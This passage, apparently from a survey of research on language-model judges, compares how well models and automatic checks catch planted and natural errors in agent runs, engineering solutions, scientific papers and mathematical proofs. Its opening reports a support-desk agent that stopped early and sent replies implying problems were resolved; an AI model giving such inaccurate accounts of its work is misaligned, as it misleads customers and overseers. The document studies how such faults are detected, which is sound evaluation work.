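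The planted version always ended with the same message, a promise to look into the matter and get back to the customer. In the seven real cases that the judge missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that sounded as if the problem had been resolved. The program that plants faults never produces such a reply. Thirteen runs is a small sample, and the same model acted as agent and judge. But the judge caught 88% of the planted cases and only 46% of the real ones, though the fault was nominally the same, and that is a reason not to apply the planted catch rates to real agents.

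Real runs can also expose false alarms. Mohammadi wrote a rule that requires the exact sequence of tool calls in the script. It caught all 50 repeated lookups and flagged no clean scripted runs. On the real agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the other automatic checks, mostly because the agent had escalated a case more than once. A detector can do well on planted faults just by learning what the unaltered records look like.

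### Wrong digits and misstated rules

Planting also lets researchers study errors that are too rare to collect. For *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) had engineers label every step of 300 language-model solutions to engineering problems. The engineers found 178 wrong steps in solutions with correct final answers, and 175 of those steps were calculation slips. The other three were too few to test whether a judge notices a false principle behind a correct answer.

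Gull and colleagues planted one defect in each of 120 clean solutions. In 60 they changed one digit of an intermediate value, and in the other 60 they misstated a rule, criterion or formula without changing any numbers. One solution in this second group computes the hydraulic radius of a channel, which is the area A of the flow divided by the length P of channel wall that the flow touches. The original step reads "R = A / P = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m". The altered step replaces A / P with P / A and keeps the same numbers.

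Four language models judged the altered step and the original step separately, with the problem and a correct solution for reference. A defect counted as caught only if the model flagged the altered step and not the original. No model flagged any original steps.

| Judge | Wrong digits caught | Misstated rules caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 52 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| GPT-5 | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
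| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 43 of 60 | 16 of 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

(MiMo failed to reply in nine of the misstated-rule cases.)

The automatic checks caught none of the 60 misstated rules. They recompute the arithmetic, look for the expected intermediate values and compare the final answer, and a misstated rule changes none of these. They are better suited to catching wrong digits, but the arithmetic check can only recompute calculations written out in a form it can read. In the solutions the engineers had labeled, it found 43% of the wrong steps behind correct answers, and 82% of its flags there were right.

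The language models could have compared the stated rule with the correct solution, but they mostly did not flag it. Their instructions may have contributed, because the prompt defined a conceptual error as applying the wrong principle or formula, whereas the altered step states the wrong formula but applies the right one. A judge could detect the mismatch and still not classify it as a conceptual error. The results give this explanation some support, since the highest count rises to 33 of 60 if the catch-all label "Other" also counts as a flag.

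A misstated rule can mislead readers even when the numbers are right and the mistake looks like a typing error. This answer is unaffected, but a reader who applied P / A to the same channel would get 1.16 instead of 0.864. The error resembles cancelling the sixes in 16/64, where a correct answer hides a rule that fails elsewhere.

Asking MiMo to assess only the altered step didn't seem to help. It caught 31% of misstated rules that way, and 32% (19 of 60) when it reviewed all the steps of a solution in a single call, except any that the arithmetic check had already flagged. However, these solutions are short, and MiMo had a correct solution for reference both times.

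### Errors in scientific papers

A research paper is much longer than an engineering solution, and the passage that exposes an error may be many pages away from it. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors in papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro separately listed each paper's main claims and then, for each claim, altered the text to undermine it.

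Xi and colleagues filtered out easy errors in two steps. The model that had written an error first judged whether it was too obvious. A fresh copy of the model, told that a claim contained a planted error, then searched the altered paper, and they kept the error only if the copy failed to find it. After these filters and some technical failures, 5% of GPT 5's errors and 32% of Gemini's remained. The final set has 713 altered papers, each with one planted error.

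One of the papers is about reviewers who collude by bidding to review each other's submissions. It reports that colluders can obtain up to 30% of the papers they want. In the original formula for assigning papers, a bid doubles a reviewer's match score. The altered formula adds 0.1 instead, which gives a bid much less influence, so the reported result no longer follows from the method. Grok 4 listed the formula sixth among seven suspicious passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed four passages and missed the formula.

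Five models from 2025 read the complete papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages in each, with the most serious first. GPT 5's list included the planted error in 39.1% of papers, the highest rate, followed by DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 at 35.2% and the other three at 19.8% to 23.4%. The passage a model ranked first contained the planted error in only 5% to 9% of papers. GPT 5 and DeepSeek usually listed nine passages and Gemini only four, which accounts for part of the gap between Gemini and the other two.

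These percentages are hard to interpret as catch rates. The filters removed the errors that a model could find, so the models would presumably have done better on an unfiltered set. But the scoring is generous, because a model gets credit for naming any passage that the error affects, including a statement of the result, even if it didn't notice the altered formula. The score also doesn't subtract the times a model would have named the same passage in the original paper, which a paired design would account for. Every model read the whole paper at once, so the results don't show how well the models would do reading it in parts.

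In *From Prose to Properties*, He, Liu and Chen (2026) planted simpler errors and compared language models with an exact checker. The checker, ARATest, turns a claim in a paper into a precise condition, such as one method scoring higher than another on every listed dataset, and tests it against the paper's tables. They made 553 changes to the tables of two machine-learning papers, each of which made a true comparison false, for instance by swapping two scores or by raising or lowering one by a single unit in its last digit.

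The checker found all 553 faults. A language model, gpt-6-luna, received the same condition and tables and found 342, or 62%. With a calculator, it found 319. Neither the checker nor the model raised a false alarm on the 19 valid tables. The checker was about nine times as fast.

In most of its misses without the calculator, the model still judged the claim correctly. A catch required it to name a comparison that the planted fault affected, and in 127 of the 211 misses it correctly rejected the claim but cited a different false comparison. Other false comparisons were available because many of the records weren't sound to begin with. For 265 of the faults, the original table already contradicted the claim somewhere else. Across all 504 distinct inputs, counting both altered and unaltered tables, the model's verdict was right on 458, or 91%.

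The model also made plain reading errors, and once accepted that 84.75 was at least as high as 84.77. Its verdict was the same in all five repetitions for only 396 of 504 distinct inputs. The calculator result is weak evidence about the effect of calculators, because the model used the tool on just 44 of those inputs and ran into a length limit on 37 of them.

The checker's perfect score is almost guaranteed, since it applied the same condition that the faults violated. Writing that condition is the hard part. Of 243 claims in 33 sets of research records, He and colleagues obtained a faithful condition with usable evidence for 54, or 22%. Most of the others needed a different method of verification. Exact checks are therefore very good at finding wrong comparisons between numbers, but they can't test most claims or detect a false rule when its numbers are correct.

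### Planted errors and natural ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that real errors differ from planted ones. Gull and colleagues planted equal numbers of wrong digits and misstated rules, although nearly all the natural errors behind correct answers in their data were calculation slips. GPT-5 caught 53% of the planted defects overall, but that figure depends on the mix the experimenters chose. If its catch rate for each type of error carried over to the natural errors, and if the three that were not calculation slips were all misstated rules, it would catch about 71% of them.

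A difference in the mix of error types is easy to correct by reporting each type separately. Differences within a type are harder to correct, as the real early stops in the support desk show. A person or program that plants errors tends to produce the same few forms, and a judge may be good at catching only those. An edit can also leave clues. In 75 of the altered support desk runs, the payout was too large but the reply still gave the correct amount, so a judge that saw the steps could notice the contradiction. The real agent always stated the amount it had paid. Mohammadi found that the judge also caught skipped eligibility checks in runs without this clue, so it wasn't relying on the clue alone to catch those errors.

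Nobody can be sure that the labels on natural errors are correct, so when a judge disagrees with a label, either may be wrong. Xi and colleagues point out that authors who withdraw a paper often don't say exactly what was wrong with it. The paper may also contain other mistakes that they never noticed. Critics who comment on published papers sometimes misunderstand them. Expert labels help but are expensive, and Gull and colleagues needed an extra round of blind review to settle 255 steps on which their engineers disagreed.

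Planting an error shows exactly what changed and where, but the change may not be a real error, and the rest of the record may not be sound. When researchers examined 59 of Gemini's planted errors in *FLAWS*, they accepted 53 as real. The other six only restated an assumption or pointed out a limitation that the paper already had. Some originals in the ARATest experiment were themselves flawed, so the starting record needs checking too. Mohammadi has the strongest labels here because a program confirmed that every original run followed the rules and ended correctly, but its records are also the most uniform and artificial.

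Planted errors are thus better suited to comparing judges on the same material and exposing their blind spots than to predicting how many errors a judge will catch in use. A judge that accepts most misstated rules even when it is given a correct solution has a weakness that natural data might never have revealed. To predict how many errors a judge will catch, researchers need at least some natural errors that they can confirm independently. In published papers, He and colleagues found two such errors. One paper reported a speedup of 8.4 times where its own table implied 8.66, and the other overstated two gains in accuracy. Both papers' authors confirmed the mistakes.

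## Step questions and whole-solution questions on human-labelled errors

Several teams have had mathematicians read solutions written by language models and mark the errors. Researchers can use these labels to test judges on natural errors and to measure how often a solution with the right answer contains a wrong step.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Zheng and colleagues also checked two problem sets of intermediate difficulty, between the grade-school problems and the hardest olympiad-level set. Of the solutions that reached the right answer, 18.8% contained wrong steps on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and 32.2% did on OlympiadBench, a harder set.

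An audit of stronger models also found many right answers with flawed reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check solutions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained with rewards for correct answers. Of 146 solutions to problems with a definite answer, 117 reached the right answer, but only 58 of those (49.6%) were sound throughout. Most of the flawed solutions contained a logical fallacy, and about a third reached their conclusion by guessing, for example by generalizing from a few cases.

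In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues had a panel of four language models read 1,920 solutions that the model Nemotron 3 Super wrote for the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The panel reported a flaw in 505 of the 1,536 solutions with the right answer. Nobody checked those reports, so the rate depends on the panel's accuracy.

| Problems | Right-answer solutions | Who looked for errors | Share with a flaw |
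|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | Mathematicians | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | Mathematicians | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | Mathematicians | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (hardest set) | 500 | Mathematicians | 51.8% |
| Online olympiad forum | 52 | Graduate students | 42% |
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 52 | Graduate students | 46% |
| International olympiad | 13 | Graduate students | 100% |
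| AIME 2026 | 1,536 | Four language models | 33% |

One recent result seems to contradict these figures. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that right answers with invalid reasoning are extremely rare on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. They argue that a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom reaches the right one. But when the task was to choose the better of two replies, where a guess is right half the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed explanation for 26% of its correct choices, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%.

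MATH is much easier than the olympiad sets, but this explains only part of the disagreement, because the mathematicians' 18.8% also comes from MATH problems. The solutions they labelled came from twelve open models from 2024 or earlier, many of them weak, so the same problems were harder for those models.

The two checks also differed in strictness. The mathematicians counted a missing justification as an error. For MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a reference solution, and nobody reported how many errors it missed. Models given a correct reference solution still accepted most of the misstated rules that Gull and colleagues planted, so such a check may understate the error rate.

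The mathematicians' figures are uncertain too. Zheng and colleagues dropped about 30% of solutions because no three of up to five annotators agreed on a label. Even among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed only 48% of the time.

Strict checks can greatly increase the share of correct answers whose reasoning is judged flawed. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 new olympiad-level problems, known as IneqMath. The solver must find either the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions. On average, models answered 43% of the problems correctly, but only 5% of their solutions had both a correct answer and reasoning that passed four automated checks. For Grok 3 mini, the figures were 71.5% and 6%. A solution fails the checks if it skips a needed justification, or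 if it uses 1.414 for √2 in a way that affects the derivation.

About 86% of right answers failed on the relation problems, which offer six options, compared with about 90% on the problems that ask for a constant. If lucky guesses from a short list caused the drop, it should be worse on the relation problems. A solver can often find the constant by trying a few simple values, so a large set of possible answers gives less protection than the argument about MATH-500 implies.

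### Three ways of asking about the same record

Early tests measured whether a language model could find a wrong step. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) describes BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 reasoning records by the model PaLM 2. The tasks were simple: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order. In one record, PaLM 2 sorts four words and leaves out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step, yet its final answer lists all four words in the correct order. People found such errors easy to locate and agreed almost perfectly on where they were.

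Tyen and colleagues tested three ways of asking a model to find the first mistake in a record. In the whole-record version, the model read the full record and either named a step or said there was no mistake. In the step version, the model judged each step in a separate call, reading the record up to that point and answering yes or no. In a longer step version, the model reasoned about each step before answering. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy, with the five tasks weighted equally. For a record with a mistake, an answer counted as correct only if it identified the exact step where the first mistake occurred.

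| What GPT-4 had to do | All records | Records with a mistake | Records without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole record and name a step | 39.8% | 35.2% | 84.5% |
| Answer yes or no at each step | 52.9% | 50.3% | 78.0% |
| Reason about each step, then answer | 43.4% | 44.4% | 36.0% |

Asking about each step located more errors but also raised more false alarms, especially when the model reasoned about each step. Tyen and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the number of calls, which fits the any-flag formula. On the bracket task, where records average about 25 steps, GPT-4 accepted 79% of sound records when it answered yes or no directly and 14% when it reasoned first. If the verdicts were independent, false-alarm rates of about 1% and 8% per step would produce those results.

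The overall scores favor the step questions because few of the records were free of mistakes. Tyen and colleagues chose records so that 85% had wrong answers, to help the annotators find as many mistakes as possible in the time they had. The share of records with a mistake ranged from 79% in arithmetic to 98% in logical deduction, so false alarms had little effect on the overall scores.

If half the records contained a mistake, GPT-4's rates would give 64% for yes-or-no questions at each step and 60% for the whole-record question, so the step questions would lead by 4 points instead of 13. The whole-record question would do better if fewer than about 30% of records contained a mistake. The step questions lead by more on balanced F1, 61 to 50. These estimates are rough because only six of the logical deduction records had no mistakes.

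The experiment doesn't show why the step questions located more errors, because they differed from the whole-solution question in three ways. With the step questions, the model couldn't see the later steps, answered yes or no instead of giving a location, and was called many times instead of once.

### Labelling every step or naming the first error

Hard2Verify, a later benchmark, changes what the judge is asked but not how much of the solution it is given. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent competitions. The 52 annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, labeled 1,860 steps and found 780 of them wrong. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed.

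Pandit and colleagues gave each judge the problem and the complete solution in a single call. One prompt asked for the first incorrect step. The other asked for a yes or no on every step, and the researchers identified the first error from those answers. Because both prompts showed the same material, the comparison isolates the effect of the question and the form of the answer. It does not test judges that see one step at a time, or judges that assess only whether the whole solution is sound.

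Labelling every step, instead of naming the first error, raised GPT-5's balanced F1 for locating that error from 69.7 to 75.7 but lowered the score of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, from 45.2 to 33.6. The counts behind these scores can be reconstructed from the published rates, which imply that 42 solutions were sound and 158 faulty. Each cell below shows the result for naming the first error before the arrow and for labelling every step after it.

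| Judge | Sound solutions accepted (of 42) | First errors located (of 158) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 → 36 | 99 → 107 | 69.7 → 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 → 34 | 83 → 81 | 52.5 → 62.8 |
| o3 | 31 → 38 | 74 → 72 | 57.3 → 60.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 22 → 38 | 63 → 67 | 45.3 → 57.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 → 41 | 41 → 38 | 39.3 → 38.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 37 → 41 | 48 → 32 | 45.2 → 33.6 |

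Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a judge look more closely at each one, which helps strong models and hurts weak ones. GPT-5's result fits this explanation, since it located eight more errors when it labelled every step. But Gemini's gain of ten points came entirely from accepting more sound solutions, and it located two fewer errors. Of all 23 models, 19 raised fewer false alarms when they labelled every step, but only 10 located more errors.

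The wording may be the cause. Unlike a request to label each step, an instruction to identify the first incorrect step suggests that there is one, even though the prompt allows the judge to answer that every step is correct.

The result is the opposite of GPT-4's on BIG-Bench Mistake, where the step questions raised more false alarms. Each step had its own call in that test, whereas one call produced all the labels here, so a judge that had analysed the solution correctly could use that analysis for every step. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 5.7% of sound steps. With about nine steps per solution, it would have rejected about 42% of sound solutions if its verdicts were independent, but it rejected only 6 of the 42 sound solutions (14%). Some of its false alarms must have been on sound steps in faulty solutions.

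These scores support only limited conclusions because there were few sound solutions, and each sound solution accounts for 2.4 percentage points of the acceptance rate. Finding the exact step remained much harder than noticing a problem. When GPT-5 labelled every step, it flagged 148 of the 158 faulty solutions but located the first error in 107.

Weak judges mostly erred by accepting wrong steps. GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of correct steps but caught only 14% of wrong ones. In one solution to an olympiad problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved that two expressions were equal for a single input, then stated that they were equal in general. The annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without mentioning the unsupported generalization. The best process reward model (PRM) scored 37.3 for locating the first error.

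Raising the judges' reasoning effort helped more than repeating their readings. When gpt-oss-20B labelled steps at high reasoning effort instead of low, its balanced F1 over individual steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9. A majority vote over up to 16 low-effort readings made almost no difference.

Newer models have not all improved on these scores. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same labelling prompt in 2026 and got a balanced F1 of 85.3 over individual steps, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5 in the original paper.

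### One verdict or many on the same solution

The audit by Guo and colleagues includes a more direct comparison of whole-solution and step-level judgment. In one condition, a model read the solution and gave a single verdict. In the other, it judged each step in a separate call, under the any-flag rule, deciding whether the step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. The model could see the whole solution in both conditions.

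Guo and colleagues also ran each version with and without a list of errors to look for, such as circular reasoning and mishandled inequalities. They scored the judges by ordinary F1, treating flawed solutions as the positive class.

| Model | Whole solution | Each step | Whole solution, with error list | Each step, with error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
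| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

Judging each step scored higher than giving a single verdict in seven of the eight comparisons, by about 5 points on average. Adding the error list raised scores by about 10 points with either method. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest of the four models, judging each step lowered the score without the list and raised it by only 0.6 points with it.

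The measure favors judges that reject often. About 60% of the audited solutions with a definite answer were flawed, so a judge that rejected every solution in that group, sound or flawed, would score 75. Guo and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates, so some of the gain from judging each step may come from the any-flag rule rejecting more solutions, including sound ones. When Yeadon and colleagues gave faulty and sound solutions equal weight, their stepwise judges did slightly worse than single readings of the whole solution, though the stepwise judges could not see later steps.

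The advantage of judging each step seemed to grow with the length of the solution. On solutions of more than nine steps, QwQ-32B scored 85.7 when it judged each step and 66.7 when it gave one verdict, with the error list in both cases. But three quarters of the solutions had seven steps or fewer, so this comparison includes only a few solutions.

### Showing a step with only its premises

A judge may also do better when it is shown only the earlier steps that a step depends on, as it did in experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues. Their method, PARC, first asks a language model to pick out these premises, which should be enough to verify the step. If any one of them is removed, the step should be impossible to verify.

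PARC then checks separately whether the step contains a mathematical error on its own and whether it is consistent with its premises. A program then follows the links between steps to find accumulation errors, which are valid steps that rest on a faulty one. The baseline judge saw all the earlier steps and chose among the same categories in one answer.

The gain of 6 to 16 percentage points over this baseline depends on finding the right premises. Leaving one out can make a valid step look unsupported, while including an unnecessary one only adds text. The method therefore needs to find nearly all the true premises (high recall). On MATH problems, Llama 3.1 70B found 97% of them, and 70% of the steps it named were true premises. GPT-4o found 90%. Asking about each pair of steps separately took more compute and gave worse results than asking for all of a step's premises at once.

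The test solutions came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and many were for grade-school problems. A competition proof may depend on a definition or an assumption many steps back, and a judge that receives only the selected premises cannot detect a wrong selection.

### Looking for one kind of flaw at a time

Sheng and colleagues first had a single language model assess the whole of each IneqMath solution, both the answer and the reasoning, but it agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. They replaced it with one judge for the answer and four for the reasoning, which look for conclusions drawn from a few examples, missing justifications, improper rounding, and arithmetic mistakes. The arithmetic judge turns calculations into computer code and runs the code. A solution passes only if all five judges accept it.

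The five judges had an average F1 of 0.93 against human labels. Sheng and colleagues call the four reasoning judges "step-wise", but each checks a solution for one type of flaw and none gives a verdict on every step. Their success is therefore better evidence for giving a judge a narrow question, as the error list did for Guo and colleagues, than for judging one step at a time.

The average also doesn't show how much the judges differed or how often their combined verdict was right. The judge for missing justifications was right 96% of the time, and the arithmetic judge 71%. If the judges' mistakes were independent, all five would be right on about 60% of solutions. The combined verdict would be right more often than that, because a flawed solution still fails if one judge catches the flaw and another makes a mistake.

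### Reading the whole and citing the step

*Reasoning Jury* has each juror read the problem and the complete solution, then list any flaws it finds. For each flaw, the juror must cite the steps involved, explain what went wrong, quote the evidence and rate the severity. It doesn't have to judge the other steps.

One juror found an error in a Hard2Verify solution that uses the equation r^k + r^(k−1) + … + r − k = 0. The solution claims that every root except r = 1 has an absolute value below 1. For k = 2, the equation factors as (r − 1)(r + 2) = 0, so −2 is also a root. The solution's argument rules out other roots with an absolute value of exactly 1, but not roots with larger absolute values. The juror cited the step and rated the flaw fatal because the rest of the case depended on the claim.

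After the jurors have read the solution separately, their reports go through one of two procedures. In consolidation, another model reads the solution and all the reports, then writes a single list of flaws. In deliberation, the jurors debate the flaws, and a moderator that has not seen the problem or the solution chooses which juror speaks and records the result.

Wang and colleagues scored the lists on Hard2Verify by treating cited steps as flagged and all others as accepted. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b reached a balanced F1 over individual steps of 82.3 after deliberation and 80.3 after consolidation. The best single copy reached 69.3. Claude Opus 4.6 alone scored 73.7 and cost more than six times as much as the deliberating jury. GPT-5.4 alone scored 83.9, and adding four other models raised the score only to 84.4. The juries' margins of error were about 3 points.

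Flagging every step that any juror had cited, without discussion, captured most of the improvement, and deliberation beat this rule for only four of six juries. A majority vote scored 9 to 26 points below deliberation because jurors seldom cited exactly the same steps. Repeated readings can therefore catch errors that one reading misses, but only if the rule for combining them keeps objections that a single reader raised. A majority vote discards these objections, which may also be why voting helped gpt-oss-20B so little.

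The scoring may understate how well single jurors find errors. Hard2Verify's strict labels also mark steps that depend on an error as wrong, so a juror that correctly names the source of a problem loses credit for each dependent step it leaves out. This may help explain why gpt-oss-120b scored 74.6, 5 points more than the best single juror, when Pandit and colleagues had it label every step. Pooled lists cite more steps and recover some of that credit, so part of the jury's gain may come from listing more of the affected steps rather than finding new mistakes.

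A second experiment tested whether the reports were useful. Nemotron 3 Super retried all 877 AIME solutions in which the four-model panel had reported a flaw. Of these, 57.6% already had the right answer. When the model received only the locations of the flaws, 71.2% of its new answers were right. When it also received the explanations and severity ratings, 76.2% were right. Wang and colleagues did not include a retry without feedback, so the first increase may come partly from the second attempt itself. The further 5 points are better evidence that the explanations helped, because both retries used the same locations.

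## Proof review by whole proof, by passage and by single deduction

A proof usually has no final answer to compare with an answer key, so a judge has to assess the argument itself. The judge can give one verdict on the whole proof, check it passage by passage, or check each deduction separately.

### From the whole proof to short passages

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares judgments of whole proofs with judgments of passages. A language model checks each proof several times, and one report of a serious error is enough to reject it. This is the any-flag rule again, applied to repeated readings or to passages instead of single steps.

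The simplest version of proof review has the model check the whole proof n times with the same prompt. Another version splits the proof into passages of at most k lines and has the model check each passage once, with the complete proof still provided each time.

The progressive version starts with the whole proof and narrows the question in rounds:

1. The model checks the whole proof.
2. If the proof passes, a program cuts it in half, and the model checks each half.
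3. If both halves pass, the program halves them again, and so on for up to n rounds. It stops cutting when the pieces reach a minimum length.
4. The procedure rejects a proof after any round in which a check finds a serious error, and accepts a proof that passes every round.

The number of checks doubles each round, so a proof receives at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 checks in n rounds. With three rounds, a proof with a glaring error may need one check, while a sound proof may need seven. The first round can also catch faults that no single passage contains, such as a missing case.

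A preliminary test used 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level proof problems that people had graded out of 7. Only solutions with full marks counted as sound. A subset of 300 gave similar results, so the team used it for its main comparisons. The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini on all 1,000. The 66% is calculated from the reported balanced F1 and false-alarm rate.

| Method | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced F1 |
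|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole proof | 66% | 8% | 0.77 |
| Progressive, three rounds | 82% | 15% | 0.83 |

The progressive version caught about 16 more of every hundred faulty proofs and rejected about 7 more of every hundred sound ones. By these labels, most of the extra rejections would be correct only if more than about 30% of the proofs were faulty.

Some of the misses may come from the scoring. The model was instructed to pass proofs with minor, easily fixed slips, but a solution that lost a single point for such a slip counted as faulty.

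### Why one objection can be better than a vote

On the 300-proof subset, results improved steadily with more whole-proof readings under the any-flag rule but hardly changed under majority voting. *Pessimistic Verification* attributes this to models often noticing a given error in only a few of their readings. Suppose a model notices a subtle error 30% of the time, independently on each reading. Three readings then catch the error 66% of the time if one objection is enough, but only 22% of the time if a majority must object, which is worse than reading once.

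The paper argues that mistaken objections, which would cause sound proofs to be rejected, are rare because current models usually give sound reasoning before they point to an error.

The published scores allow a rough check of this. On the subset, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 7.7% of sound proofs in one reading. If its false alarms were independent, at least one of twelve readings would flag about 62% of sound proofs. But the balanced F1 after twelve readings was 0.87, which requires accepting at least about 77% of sound proofs, even if every faulty proof is caught. The model must therefore have flagged many of the same proofs repeatedly, so extra readings wrongly reject fewer proofs than independence would predict. The repeated flags also raise the possibility that some of these "sound" proofs contain real errors.

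Repeated readings are expensive, though. The next table compares methods on the 300-proof subset.

| Judge and method | Balanced F1 | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one whole-proof reading | 0.78 | $0.0060 |
| GPT-5-mini, twelve whole-proof readings | 0.87 | $0.0714 |
| GPT-5-mini, progressive, three rounds | 0.85 | $0.0143 |
| Qwen3-30B, one whole-proof reading | 0.52 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B, twelve whole-proof readings | 0.77 | $0.0175 |
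| Qwen3-30B, progressive, three rounds | 0.79 | $0.0049 |

The progressive version did about as well as twelve readings at 20% to 30% of the price. Some of that saving comes from stopping early rather than from asking narrower questions. The twelve readings ran in parallel, so the overseer paid for all of them even when the first one found an error. A judge that read the whole proof several times in sequence could also stop at the first objection.

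The fixed-passage version gives better evidence that narrow questions help, because it goes through the proof only once. It was better at finding errors than either a single whole-proof reading or repeated readings that used a similar amount of compute, but its results varied more across datasets.

### When the judge is right and the label is wrong

*Pessimistic Verification* also examined a sample of the progressive version's apparent false alarms, in which the model rejected a proof that graders had given full marks. It classed the model's objections as critical if they identified a serious error or gap that the graders had missed, minor if they concerned a typo or an easily fixed slip, and nonsense if they were mistaken.

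| Judge | Objections reviewed | Nonsense | Minor | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The benchmark counts all 20 of GPT-5's objections and all 20 of Qwen's as mistakes, though only two of GPT-5's were nonsense, compared with 18 of Qwen's. Its scores therefore understate the gap between strong and weak judges. They also penalize a stricter method when it finds errors that the graders missed, so they are unreliable for comparing one reading with many when the judge is strong.

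If half of all GPT-5-mini's apparent false alarms were correct objections, as in the sample, its false-alarm rate under the progressive version would fall from 15% to about 8%. Its rate for a single reading would probably fall too, but nobody reviewed those objections separately.

The correction could also lower the catch rates. The reviewers looked only at proofs the judge had rejected, so they would not have found errors that both the judge and the graders missed. They were also reviewing their own method and could see the model's objections, and blind reviewers might have accepted fewer of them.

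The paper also questions the labels in Hard2Verify, which experts had reviewed in several rounds, but this count covers only the olympiad proofs. For a third test set, the team had GPT-5 label proofs of university-level problems and used the labels to assess weaker models. These labels contain GPT-5's oversights instead of the graders', and a judge that misses the same errors would be marked correct.

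Another experiment used hand grading instead of benchmark labels. Gemini 3 Pro wrote solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and revised them in response to a judge's objections, and the team graded the final versions. The model scored 13 of 42 points without a judge, 17 with twelve whole-proof readings of each draft, and 22 with four progressive rounds. The progressive version also used about a quarter fewer tokens than the repeated readings. But four of its five extra points came from one problem, and on another problem both judged versions scored lower than the original attempt, so the experiment is better evidence for checking and revising in general than for any particular way of checking.

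### Making each deduction show its sources

A judge can also check a proof one deduction at a time. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) had an AI agent expand each deduction into a more detailed argument, on the theory that an invalid step will be hard to expand.

For each step, the agent lists the local premises from the proof itself, the outside theorems, and the routine background rules of logic and algebra. One of Sun's examples is the step "a² is even, so a is even" in the usual proof that √2 is irrational. Its local premises are that a is an integer and that a² is even. The outside theorem is that any integer with an even square is even. The only background rules the step needs are those of elementary logic.

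Every step starts as "open". The agent may mark it "verified" only after completing the detailed argument and giving a proof or a precise reference for each outside theorem. To mark it "flawed", the agent must name a specific fault, such as a false statement or a theorem whose conditions don't hold. It then rechecks the fault and reopens the step if the objection was a quibble. The agent can also split a step that contains several deductions.

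The agent accepts a proof once it has verified every step, and rejects it if a fault remains after the second investigation. It also rejects a proof after five consecutive attempts without progress, so it can reject a proof without finding an error.

Sun tested the method on 21 proofs written by AI systems for First Proof, a challenge consisting of research-level problems. Experts had judged 11 valid and 10 flawed. Sun ran the method on Codex 5.4 and compared it with three simpler pipelines. In the first, GPT-5.4 gave a verdict on the whole proof. In the second, Codex also gave a whole-proof verdict but was told to be strict and read sentence by sentence. In the third, Codex evaluated each sentence in turn, without the lists of sources or the three states. A pipeline got credit for a flawed proof only if it rejected the proof and identified an offending step. The table gives averages over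 three runs.

| Pipeline | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Correct overall (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Codex 5.4, full method | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Plain sentence-by-sentence reading tied with the full method, although Sun describes the full method as significantly better than all three alternatives. The full method caught one more flawed proof but also rejected one more valid one, a difference that could easily be chance.

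The larger difference is between Codex's whole-proof verdicts and its separate evaluations of sentences, which caught more flawed proofs and also accepted more valid ones. That is encouraging for step-level judgment because, under the any-flag formula, more verdicts should bring more false alarms. But the difference is fewer than three proofs. Repeating the runs shows whether a pipeline is consistent but doesn't add new proofs, and even a perfect score on ten flawed proofs is compatible with a true catch rate of about 70%.

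### A valid deduction from a false theorem

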